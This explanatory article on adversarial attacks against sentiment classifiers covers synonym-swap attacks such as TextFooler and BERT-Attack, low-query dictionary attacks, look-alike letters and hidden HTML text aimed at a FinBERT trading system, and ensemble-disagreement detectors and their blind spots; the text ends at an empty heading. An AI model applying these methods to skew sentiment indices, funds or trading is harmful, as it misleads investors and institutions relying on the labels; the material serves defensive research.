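# Adversarial text that evades sentiment classifiers, and whether ensemble disagreement can flag it

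## What sentiment classifiers do and how their disagreement is measured

A sentiment classifier is a computer model that labels the feeling in a piece of text, usually as positive, negative or neutral. Companies use these models on product reviews, economists on newspapers, and investors on social media, mostly because there is too much text for people to read. The models make mistakes, and people can often cause a particular mistake deliberately. Swapping a word for a synonym, or a letter for a similar-looking one from another alphabet, may change the label without changing how people read the text. Researchers call a text altered in this way an adversarial example.

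One proposed defence runs several classifiers (an ensemble) on the same text and treats disagreement among them as a warning that somebody has tampered with it. Disagreement can be measured in several ways, and these measures do not always rise and fall together.

### From text to label

*Behind the pipeline*, a lesson from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, works through the sentence "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life." A program called a tokeniser splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a fixed whole number from a list. "Hate", for instance, always becomes 5223. "HuggingFace" isn't on the list, so the tokeniser splits it in two. With a marker added at each end, the sentence becomes 16 numbers.

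The network represents each token as a row of 768 numbers and adjusts each row based on the surrounding tokens. A final layer converts these rows into one raw score per label, here −1.5607 for negative and 1.6123 for positive. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. This gives 0.0402 for negative and 0.9598 for positive, so the classifier chooses positive, the label with the higher probability.

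The label doesn't show how high the probability was. Texts with positive probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, though a small change in probability would flip only the first. The decision boundary is the point where the label switches, which is 0.5 when there are two labels.

FinBERT, a widely used classifier for financial text, works in the same way with three labels. It is a general language model that was trained further on Reuters financial news and then on roughly 4,800 sentences labelled by hand (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *From dictionaries to AI*, compares FinBERT with two other methods. A dictionary method counts words from a fixed list (96 positive and 295 negative terms in the paper), so it gives "the contraction is deepening" and "the contraction is easing" the same score. A chatbot such as ChatGPT needs only written instructions and writes out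 the label as its answer, but the answer can vary from run to run and with the wording of the instructions.

### An index built from Reddit posts

Wagner and Metzler used the chatbot method on a large scale in *When the crowd speaks*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper. They ran over eight million Reddit posts from 2015 to April 2026 through ChatGPT 5.1 to track the mood of retail investors, private people who trade for themselves, faster than surveys can. Retail investors accounted for 10% of US share trading in 2010, nearly 25% during the pandemic and 17% in early 2026, and Wagner and Metzler argue that these investors can together amplify market swings.

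ChatGPT 5.1 gives each post a sentiment and a topic, and Wagner and Metzler discard posts that have no investment topic. The gauge uses about half of the collection, a little over four million posts, according to Crowdfund Insider's *European Central Bank*. By November the collection had passed nine million posts, according to Reuters' *ECB economists turn to Reddit and AI to read investors' mood* (2026). Posts with more upvotes and comments count for more, on a logarithmic scale that keeps a single viral post from dominating the index. Wagner and Metzler then convert each day's positive total to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations it lies from the past year's average, and do the same for the negative total. The index is the positive z-score minus the negative one. If positive posts were 1.5 standard deviations above their average and negative posts were 0.5 below theirs,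 the day would score 2.0. They smooth the result over seven days and report it weekly, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Study Links Reddit Sentiment Gauge With S&P 500 Returns* (2026).

Changes in the index are associated with next-day returns on the S&P 500, mainly when the market is falling, but this does not establish whether the posts move prices.

Wagner and Metzler also ran FinBERT on Reddit posts, where it performed poorly. It labelled far too many posts neutral and made errors on irony, slang and humour, perhaps because it was trained on newswire text. Only positive and negative posts enter the index, so every post wrongly labelled neutral is left out.

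FinBERT has a better record on news. In *Measuring sentiment news with transformer-based language models*, Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026) applied it to 143,755 financial articles and had 444 people rate 588 of them. FinBERT agreed with the human readers more closely than dictionary-based word counting did. The result suggests that the trouble on Reddit comes from the kind of text, but it does not show how FinBERT would compare with ChatGPT on the same articles.

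Classifiers can disagree on text that nobody has tampered with, so disagreement alone is not proof of an attack. FinBERT and ChatGPT, for example, can give different labels to an ordinary Reddit post. Even on the sober prose of the ECB's Financial Stability Review, Fell and colleagues found correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 between the sentiment series from their three methods. That agreement is close enough to follow a trend over twenty years, but the methods could still classify many individual sentences differently.

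Other institutions use such labels too. *Nowcasting the euro area with social interaction* (Boss, Longo and Onorante, 2026) estimates inflation and unemployment from Reddit posts and their comment threads. *ECB perception of non-banks* (Dalloul and Mimun, 2026) tracks the tone of ECB speeches since 1998, using a language model that the two researchers trained on 1,300 sentences they had labelled themselves. *Social media sentiment and retail trading behaviour* (2026), by analysts at ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, finds that retail investors sell more than they buy when online sentiment is positive.

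Some investments depend directly on sentiment labels. The VanEck Social Sentiment ETF, an exchange-traded fund, holds the 75 large US stocks with the most positive online talk and revises the list every month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The ETF That Lets Reddit Drive Its Portfolio Has a Serious Problem* (2026). A person with a stake in one of those stocks has a reason to want a different label, or to shift the total by adding posts.

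### What counts as an adversarial example

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, a paper on detecting altered texts, give a standard definition. Let f be the classifier, x the original text and x∗ the altered one. Then x∗ is an adversarial example if

f(x∗) ≠ f(x), and Cᵢ(x, x∗) = 1 for every i from 1 to n.

Each C is a test that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One test might check that a replacement word is the same part of speech as the original, and another that a separate model scores the two sentences as close in meaning. Without these tests, changing "I loved it" to "I hated it" would count as an attack under this definition, even though the label should change.

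Automatic tests only approximate a human reader's judgment. Yin and colleagues paid people to rate from 1 to 5 how well altered texts kept the original meaning, and the averages were 3.96 for film reviews and 4.11 for Yelp reviews. The meaning mostly survives, but some of the attacks counted as successful in the literature probably also change a careful reader's interpretation slightly.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted texts on which the attack changes the classifier's answer. It depends on how the researchers count. Yin and colleagues attack only texts that the classifier originally got right. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of tests with a single limit on the distance between the original and altered texts. It also counts an attack as successful if any one of several altered versions of a text works, which gives a higher success rate than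 a single try would.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the victim model, the classifier they are attacking. In the white-box case, an attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each token affects the scores, then choose changes accordingly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, regards this case mainly as a way to test a system against the worst possible adversary, since few outsiders have that much access.

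In the score-based, or soft-label, setting, an attacker sees only the classifier's scores and has to find effective changes by trial and error. A common procedure is to delete one word at a time, note how far the probability of the correct label falls, and then try synonyms for the words that mattered most.

If the service returns only a label, that procedure fails, because the label doesn't change until the text crosses the decision boundary. Attackers in this setting (decision-based, or hard-label) look for the boundary itself. Liu and colleagues' LeapAttack, for example, estimates where the boundary lies and moves the altered text towards it in small steps. This takes many queries, which a provider may limit or notice, though NIST says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

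Some attackers cannot query the victim model. They build their text against a surrogate, a model of their own, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the victim. Transfer is harder with text than with images because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel can, and because two models may split the same sentence into different tokens. A Reddit user trying to move the ECB's index would probably need a surrogate, since the index is published as a total, without labels for individual posts. But the labelling model is a commercial product, and a similar one would be easy to find.

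Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack. NIST insists on testing defences against such attacks, and the studies it reviews support this. One team got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another got past 13 published defences.

### Scoring an alarm

A detector gives every text a suspicion score and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither is very informative alone. Yin and colleagues set the threshold so that each detector flags at most 10% of ordinary texts, then compare the detectors' true positive rates.

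The AUC, which does not depend on choosing a threshold, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial text a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 50% is equivalent to guessing, and 100% is perfect ranking. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would accept.

A false positive rate of 10% is lenient, since it allows up to 800,000 false alarms over eight million posts. Yin and colleagues, like many others, also test on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary texts, although attacks may be rare in practice. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks with a false positive rate of 10%. On a balanced test, its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 89%. If only one post in a thousand is adversarial, then among a million posts the detector catches 800 of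 the 1,000 attacks but also flags 99,900 ordinary posts, so its precision is below 1%. Papers sometimes confuse precision with the true positive rate. The wording in *ADDMU*, for example, defines one by the formula for the other.

### Three ways to measure disagreement

Suppose that T classifiers each give a text a probability pᵢ of being positive, and that the average is p̄.

The crudest measure of disagreement is the split vote, which turns each classifier's probability into a label and takes the share of classifiers outside the majority. Because it needs only labels, it is the natural choice for chatbots that return a single word. But it treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 as a full disagreement, and 0.51 and 0.99 as none.

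Variance uses the probabilities themselves:

variance = (1/T) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

With two labels, the variance of the classifiers' probabilities ranges from 0, when all the classifiers give the same probability, to 0.25, when half give 0 and half give 1. With three or more labels, Yin and colleagues compute a variance for each label and take the mean.

Mutual information takes a little more work. It starts from entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is. For two labels,

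H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which gives 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 at complete certainty. Then

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

The first term is the uncertainty in the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual classifiers. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from the classifiers disagreeing with one another.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain why the subtraction matters. A text can be hard to label because it is ambiguous, in which case more training would not help, or because it is far from anything in the training data, where models are poorly constrained and may disagree. Entropy alone is high in both cases, while mutual information should be high only in the second, which is where Smith and Gal expect adversarial examples to lie. Their experiments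 used images, and their "classifiers" were repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off (dropout), but the formula is the same for separate models. They also showed that variance is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. This would explain why variance, which takes less computation, tends to work about as well.

Disagreement between classifiers is different from low confidence in a single classifier. A classifier that returns 0.55 is close to its decision boundary, perhaps because the review is lukewarm. Two classifiers can each be 95% confident in opposite labels, and checking either one's confidence alone would not reveal the disagreement.

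### Five classifiers, one text

Suppose five classifiers give a favourable review positive probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.88. An attacker then changes a few words and fools only the third classifier, whose probability drops to 0.10. The mean is now 0.75, and the five probabilities differ from it by 0.20, 0.15, −0.65, 0.17 and 0.13. The variance, which is the mean of the squared differences, is 0.106, and the third classifier accounts for about four fifths of it.

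If the altered text fools all five models, their probabilities might be 0.08, 0.10, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.10. The average is 0.09, and the variance is only about 0.0006 because every model is close to that average. The table adds a lukewarm review for comparison.

| Text | Positive probabilities | Votes (positive–negative) | Variance | Entropy of the average (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
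| Unaltered review | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.92, 0.88 | 5–0 | 0.0006 | 0.44 | 0.005 |
| One classifier fooled | 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.92, 0.88 | 4–1 | 0.106 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| All five fooled | 0.08, 0.10, 0.05, 0.12, 0.10 | 0–5 | 0.0006 | 0.44 | 0.005 |
| Lukewarm review | 0.52, 0.47, 0.51, 0.55, 0.46 | 3–2 | 0.0011 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

The lukewarm review produces the most divided vote and the highest entropy, but variance and mutual information stay close to zero because all five classifiers assign it similar probabilities that don't clearly favor any label. A detector that counted votes would wrongly flag this review.

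When an attack fools only one of the five classifiers, the majority still gives the right label, so the alarm is of limited use for that text. The alarm is more useful when the attack fools three of the five. For example, probabilities of 0.10, 0.08, 0.12, 0.90 and 0.95 produce the wrong majority label and a variance of 0.164, which is higher than when one classifier was fooled.

The rows for the unaltered review and the fully successful attack have identical scores because the attack exactly swaps the positive and negative probabilities, and none of the three measures depends on which label the classifiers agree on. No threshold on these measures can therefore separate the two texts. Smith and Gal note that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so an attack that makes the ensemble confident in the wrong label also keeps this warning signal low.

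## Synonym swaps that flip movie and product reviews

TextFooler, a program from *Is BERT Really Robust?* by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), replaces words in a review with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its label. The results are dated, since the strongest model tested was BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which has only 110 million parameters, small by current standards. But researchers still compare new attacks and defences with TextFooler, and the results remain relevant to some classifiers in use, such as FinBERT, which is based on BERT.

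### How TextFooler works

The program works in the score-based setting. It first deletes each word in turn and gives it a score:

importance of a word = P(correct label | whole review) − P(correct label | review without the word)

If deleting a word flips the label, the program adds the rise in the wrong label's probability to that word's importance score, doubling it when there are only two labels. It then sorts the words by importance and skips function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

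Starting with the most important word, the program collects up to 50 candidate replacements from a word embedding, a table that gives every word a list of numbers so that related words have similar lists. Jin and colleagues used a table whose makers had pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart. A candidate needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The program discards candidates that are a different part of speech and tries each of the others in the sentence. It uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to estimate how close the new sentence is in meaning to the old one, and drops any candidate that scores too low.

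If any of the remaining candidates flip the victim's label, the program takes the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and the attack ends. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

One review in the paper reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack targeted an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. The review and the swaps below are real, but the probabilities are illustrative.

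Suppose the victim classifier gives the review a 0.97 probability of being negative. Without "contrived" this falls to 0.70, so the word's importance is 0.27. The importance of "totally" is 0.17, of "situations" 0.09, and of "characters" only 0.01. The program therefore starts with "contrived". No candidate replacement flips the label, so the program keeps "engineered", which lowers the probability most, to 0.74. Changing "totally" to "fully" lowers it to 0.58, and changing "situations" to "circumstances" lowers it to 0.46, past the decision boundary, so the program stops. The result is "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." Three of the twelve words have changed, and the review is still plainly negative.

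### What it did to the classifiers

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 examples from each of three review collections. IMDB contains long film reviews, Yelp contains reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and the Rotten Tomatoes collection contains single sentences about films.

| Reviews (average length) | Victim | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
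| IMDB (215 words) | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (152 words) | BERT | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (20 words) | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| Yelp | LSTM | 96.0% | 2.1% | 10.6% | 629 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | LSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |

The attack succeeds on 85.0% of the IMDB reviews that BERT originally classified correctly, calculated as (90.9 − 13.6) / 90.9. The same calculation gives 93.2% for Yelp and 86.6% for Rotten Tomatoes. The attack changes about 13 words in a typical IMDB review and 21 in a Yelp review, which is more than the small percentages of words changed might suggest.

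Much of the attack's effect comes from how it ranks words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the full attack. Removing the sentence-similarity check had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy a little further, to 6.2% on Rotten Tomatoes and 11.2% on IMDB. A strict check would probably have limited the attack more, so this one may have let through some poor synonyms.

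Small shifts in meaning could also add up to a large one, because the encoder in the printed algorithm compares each candidate sentence with the partly altered version. The accompanying text, however, describes a comparison with the original, which would prevent this.

### Other ways to choose a replacement

PWWS, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* by Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), takes its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-compiled, dictionary-like database. It can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another. It first finds the best replacement for every word, then ranks the swaps by how much each lowers the probability of the correct label, weighted by the original word's importance. This cut an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 84.86% to 2.00% while changing 3.38% of the words. One swap, "funny"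 to "laughable", was enough to turn a positive label with 96.72% confidence into a negative one with 74.78%. In another review, the only edit was to put a 7 into the reviewer's rating of 1/10. That edit counts as a success even though the rating is probably the review's clearest statement of opinion.

WordNet and TextFooler's embedding propose synonyms without using the rest of the sentence. BAE and BERT-Attack instead get their proposals from BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words from the surrounding text. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) replaces a word with one BERT predicts, or inserts a predicted word beside it. The sentence usually stays fluent. TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises".

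A fluent replacement can reverse a review's meaning, since "bad" fits the gap in "the food was ___" as well as "good" does. Garg and Ramakrishnan filter candidates by sentence similarity to prevent such reversals. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible while BERT generates replacements, which tends to produce words closer to it. For sentiment tasks, it also removes known antonyms. It reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of words, with 454 queries per review, fewer than half as many as TextFooler. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some antonyms and unrelated words still get through.

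### An attack with about 30 queries

Heavy querying can give an attacker away, and several groups have tried to reduce the number of queries, though not always for stealth. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) wanted to make testing require less computation for researchers with little computing power.

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, move most of the search to a preparation stage. They took the 200 most frequent content words in the IMDB reviews, found 100 reviews containing each, and ran a modified TextFooler on them. They recorded and scored every swap that helped flip a review. A swap scores higher if it sharply lowers the classifier's confidence, often flips labels, and has a large effect in a simplified model of the classifier. It scores lower if it distorts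 the sentence.

The result is two dictionaries of harmful swaps, one for making positive reviews look negative and one for the reverse, with very little overlap. For instance, changing "brilliant" to "brainy" can make a positive review look negative, but the opposite swap does not reliably make a negative review look positive.

To attack a new review, the program gets the victim's label for it, picks the matching dictionary and applies the highest-scoring swaps until the label flips. It stops after 30 swaps if the label hasn't flipped. If the attack succeeds, the program undoes any unnecessary swaps. As Enhos and colleagues describe them, these steps require only labels from the victim, although the preparation also requires probabilities.

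The researchers trained a BERT classifier on 1,000 IMDB reviews and tested each attack against it on 1,000 others. The table includes E2A, an earlier attack that learns which words matter from a separate set of texts but does not rank their replacements.

| Attack on BERT, IMDB reviews | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 14.06% | 106.73 |
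| PWWS | 97.39% | 7.35% | 1,438.79 |
| BAE | 55.31% | 3.01% | 804.56 |
| BERT-Attack | 99.58% | 4.23% | 787.34 |
| E2A | 99.36% | 4.07% | 39.26 |
| Enhos and colleagues, dictionary from the victim | 98.51% | 5.43% | 29.11 |
| The same, after 2,000 practice attacks | 99.70% | 5.35% | 27.49 |
| Enhos and colleagues, dictionary from a similar model | 97.73% | 5.03% | 31.22 |
| The same, after 2,000 practice attacks | 99.29% | 4.98% | 30.01 |

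The best version needs 30% fewer queries than E2A and 74% fewer than TextFooler. These comparisons hold only within the table. TextFooler's query count here is less than a tenth of what Jin and colleagues reported for BERT on IMDB, so the two experiments must have differed importantly.

The count of 27.49 queries also leaves out the preparation. At about 29 queries each, the 2,000 practice attacks alone would take some 58,000 queries, which would be hard to hide. An attacker could avoid most of these by building the dictionary on a surrogate. That version still succeeded 97.73% of the time with about 31 queries, without any practice on the victim, which is more worrying for a provider that relies on limiting queries. The dictionary from BERT also worked on two older kinds of network. It fooled a convolutional network 96.77% of the time with 35.26 queries and a recurrent one 96.40% of the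 time with 33.64, though such networks are generally easier to fool.

Training made the swaps more effective, but their average similarity to the original text fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.94. The program rewards a swap for flipping the label, regardless of how the swap changes the meaning.

### Does the meaning survive?

In small human checks of most of these attacks, readers usually gave the altered text the same sentiment label as the original. Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers label original and altered Rotten Tomatoes sentences, and the labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time. Ren and colleagues used six online workers, who correctly labelled 98% of original IMDB reviews and 93% of those that PWWS had altered to fool a convolutional network. With three annotators, Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 91% to 85%. Most recently, Enhos and colleagues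 used five English teachers, who on average gave 95.6 of 100 altered texts their original label. But the teachers rated similarity to the original at only 3.6 out of 5 and often called the writing "clunky" or "unnatural".

A word swap can change a review's meaning without changing its sentiment, as when "an awful film" becomes "a dull film". In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested whether successful attacks preserved meaning. For each combination of attack program and dataset, they collected ten judgments from online workers on each of 100 successful attacks. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." A score of 4 out of 5 meant "agree".

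TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". Those from GeneticAttack, an earlier program that breeds altered texts over many generations, averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues argue that earlier studies got higher scores partly because they asked whether two texts were "similar". People tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. In one TextFooler example, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

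#### Stricter limits on similarity

Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that matched human judgment. They asked workers about word pairs and whole sentences at different similarity levels, and chose minimums of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also added a grammar checker and reran TextFooler's search on BERT.

The average rating for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on Rotten Tomatoes. The success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp, and from 86.6% to 10.6% on Rotten Tomatoes.

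Most of the fall in the attack's success rate came from the limit on synonyms. Removing only that limit raised success on IMDB back to 87.1%, while removing only the grammar checker raised it to just 15.0%. So the original attack owed much of its success to loose synonyms and little to bad grammar.

A weak search might also explain the low rates, since TextFooler never revises an earlier swap. To test this, Morris and colleagues applied the same strict limits to GeneticAttack's much more thorough search. Success on Rotten Tomatoes rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, while the average number of queries rose from 27 to more than 4,400. A shortage of close synonyms is therefore the more likely explanation, at least for attacks that replace one word at a time.

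However, the strict limits also reject some good examples. In a random sample of ten attempts that the paper prints in full, TextFooler fooled BERT nine times and the strict version only once. Some of the eight lost examples were rightly rejected, such as one that changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which is arguably a different opinion. But another changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which moved BERT from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive. Few readers would object to that swap. The 13.9% success rate on IMDB is therefore best read as a low estimate of how often TextFooler finds a fair example.

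#### Whether people notice

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger study with 378 adults. They used nine word-swapping attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on texts of up to 50 words from IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes. Each participant first read five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in random order, without seeing both versions of the same text. Participants labelled each text positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw some altered texts next to the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

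| Texts | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

TextFooler's texts looked odd, but readers still understood whether the reviewer liked the film. The difference between 85.9% and 88.8% was not statistically significant. BAE's texts aroused the least suspicion of the four attacks in the table, but readers recovered the original label only slightly more often than chance. We would expect this if BERT often fills a gap with a word that fits the sentence but changes the opinion. By contrast, in Garg and Ramakrishnan's check, three annotators labelled 84% to 85% of the texts correctly when BAE only replaced words.

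The study probably overstates how suspicious ordinary readers would be. Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants at the start that a computer might have altered some of the texts, a warning that people scrolling through reviews don't get. They also sampled evenly across levels of editing, with up to 40% of the words changed, although the attacks often need far fewer changes on long reviews. Suspicion rose with the number of changed words but the share of wrong labels did not, so the sampling is less likely to have affected the share of wrong labels. Some of those labels were ordinary mistakes, since participants also mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered texts.

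More recent studies of other kinds of text have found mixed results. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) had human reviewers assess altered texts from one attack on fact-checking models. They judged that only 7% of the texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. That attack also used a gap-filling language model and could delete words. Nearly all the sampled texts targeted a model trained to resist attacks, which may have forced heavier edits.

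By contrast, *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) reports that people with experience of academic writing found synonym swaps in research papers hard to locate, even after learning that the papers contained some. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 participants compared personal statements with summaries of the events described and found the altered statements as realistic as the originals. A few odd words are probably easier to overlook in a long paper than in a 20-word review, and asking whether a statement is realistic is a looser test than asking whether it keeps its original meaning.

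Whether a swap is fair also depends on the classifier's task. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), an attack on a news classifier replaced "Congress" with "Senate". The topic is still politics, so the swap is fair for a model that sorts news by topic, but it would not be for one that checks facts.

#### How much of the success rate is left

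An attack's success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDB was 85%. If people still recognise the original label in 85.9% of the altered texts, as in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, about 73% of attempts fool the model but not the reader. Readers suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, so at most 33% of attempts also escape suspicion. Under the strict limits of Morris and colleagues, the success rate is 13.9%. BAE flipped 46% of IMDB reviews when it only replaced words, but only about 25% if readers must still recognise the original label. The figures based on reader judgments are approximate because they combine experiments with different victim models and texts.

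The usual reply is that a real attacker doesn't need a high success rate, because they can generate many altered texts and post only the ones that work. Even with the strict limits, Morris and colleagues got 825 successful examples from 9,595 Rotten Tomatoes sentences. The strict attack used about 27 queries per attempt and succeeded about one time in ten, so each usable text would take roughly 260 queries. That is manageable for an attacker who can choose which texts to post, but the attack is less useful for changing the label of a particular review, whose words may have no suitable synonyms.

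Attackers may not need to meet every standard. Morris and colleagues say that some situations call for fewer or looser limits, and Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the right criteria depend on the threat. Anyone who only wants a positive label can write a positive post, so synonym swaps are mainly useful when the attacker wants people to still read the text as negative. The swaps then have to preserve the original opinion, but polished prose may not matter, particularly on a forum where careless writing is normal. For that attacker, the 73% figure is more relevant than the 13.9%.

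The reply is convincing about security, since a modest number of valid adversarial examples is enough to do harm. But it does not show that classifiers misclassify most reviews after a few synonym swaps that preserve the meaning.

Invalid examples also complicate tests of ensemble disagreement. If an edit changes the opinion a review expresses, several classifiers may be right to agree on the new label, and a test that treats the text as an attack will wrongly count their agreement as a missed detection. Awkward examples could make a detector look better than it is if it reacts mainly to strange wording. Enhos and colleagues examined 500 altered sentences and found that their classifier still labelled many of the strangest ones correctly, while some fluent ones fooled it. An attacker could post only the fluent texts, which a detector of strange wording would miss.

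## Look-alike letters and hidden text in financial headlines

Synonym swaps leave odd words that a careful reader may notice. An attacker can avoid this by changing what readers don't see, such as the computer codes behind the letters, or text that a web page contains but doesn't display. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tried both methods on financial headlines and calculated how much the attacks cost a simulated trading system.

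Look-alike letters mostly stop the software from recognising which company a headline is about, while hidden text changes the sentiment score.

### Why look-alike letters produce different tokens

Unicode, the standard for computer text, gives every character a number. The Latin "a" is U+0061 and the Cyrillic "а" is U+0430, although they look identical in most fonts. Homoglyphs are characters that look the same but have different numbers.

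A tokeniser identifies characters by their codes rather than their shapes, so "Nvidia" with a Cyrillic last letter no longer matches the tokeniser's entry for "Nvidia". Older models replace such a word with a single token used for all unknown words. Newer ones split it into smaller pieces, and one changed character can produce a completely different sequence of pieces, according to *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026). In both cases, the network receives different numbers from those it learned to associate with the company.

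*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google Translate correctly kept "paypal" as a name when translating it into Russian, but translated it as the Russian word for "father" when one "a" was Cyrillic.

Invisible characters can have a similar effect. A zero-width space, for example, takes up no room on the screen, but inside a word it can make the tokeniser split the word in two. *Fall of Giants* (2021) lists 24 such characters and describes a 2018 phishing campaign that put them in malicious links to get past Microsoft's filters.

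### A one-day attack on a trading system

Rizvani and colleagues' system trades ten large US stocks: Alphabet, Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Eli Lilly, JPMorgan and Exxon Mobil. An LSTM forecasts each stock's next daily price from the previous 50 days of prices and trading volumes. Separately, a language model matches each headline to one of the ten companies or marks it "unrecognized", and FinBERT scores its sentiment from −1 to 1. The system averages each stock's scores for the day, smooths them over seven days and combines them with the forecast:

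signal = w₁ × forecast price change + w₂ × smoothed sentiment

The two weights add up to 1. The system buys the stock if the signal is above a threshold, bets on a fall if the signal is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash.

The simulation started with $1 million and ran for 14 months, from February 2024 to April 2025, with trading costs included. The return was 7.9% with price forecasts alone and 19.22% with headlines added.

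Rizvani and colleagues simulated an attacker who works outside the system, knows one of its stocks and can alter headlines about that stock on a single day. The first attack replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic look-alikes. The second added the words "losses and layoffs" inside HTML code that stops a browser from displaying them. They tried each attack on every stock for every day with a relevant headline, about 8,000 attacks in total.

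The two attacks had different effects on nine Nvidia headlines from 1 August 2024. The system matched eight of them to Nvidia before the look-alike attack and none afterwards, but their average sentiment rose only from 0.50 to 0.54. Hidden text lowered the average from 0.50 to −0.89. Smoothing over seven days would reduce that fall to about 0.2, but the effect would last for a week.

| Results with FinBERT | Look-alike letters | Hidden text |
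|---|---|---|
| Effect on headlines | 5,957 of 6,012 not matched to their company | 65.6% changed from positive to negative or the reverse |
| Mean change in 14-month return | −3.67 percentage points | −3.18 percentage points |
| Worst case | −17.70 points (Tesla, 28 February 2024) | −17.7 points (same stock and day) |
| Largest gain | +4.58 points (Nvidia, 29 February 2024) | Not given |

The 99.1% failure rate for look-alike letters includes headlines that would have failed anyway, since the system matched only 90.0% before the attack. Rizvani and colleagues attribute this matching step to FinBERT as well. But FinBERT returns sentiment labels and doesn't follow written instructions, so it's unclear how it could have matched headlines.

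#### How much the returns show

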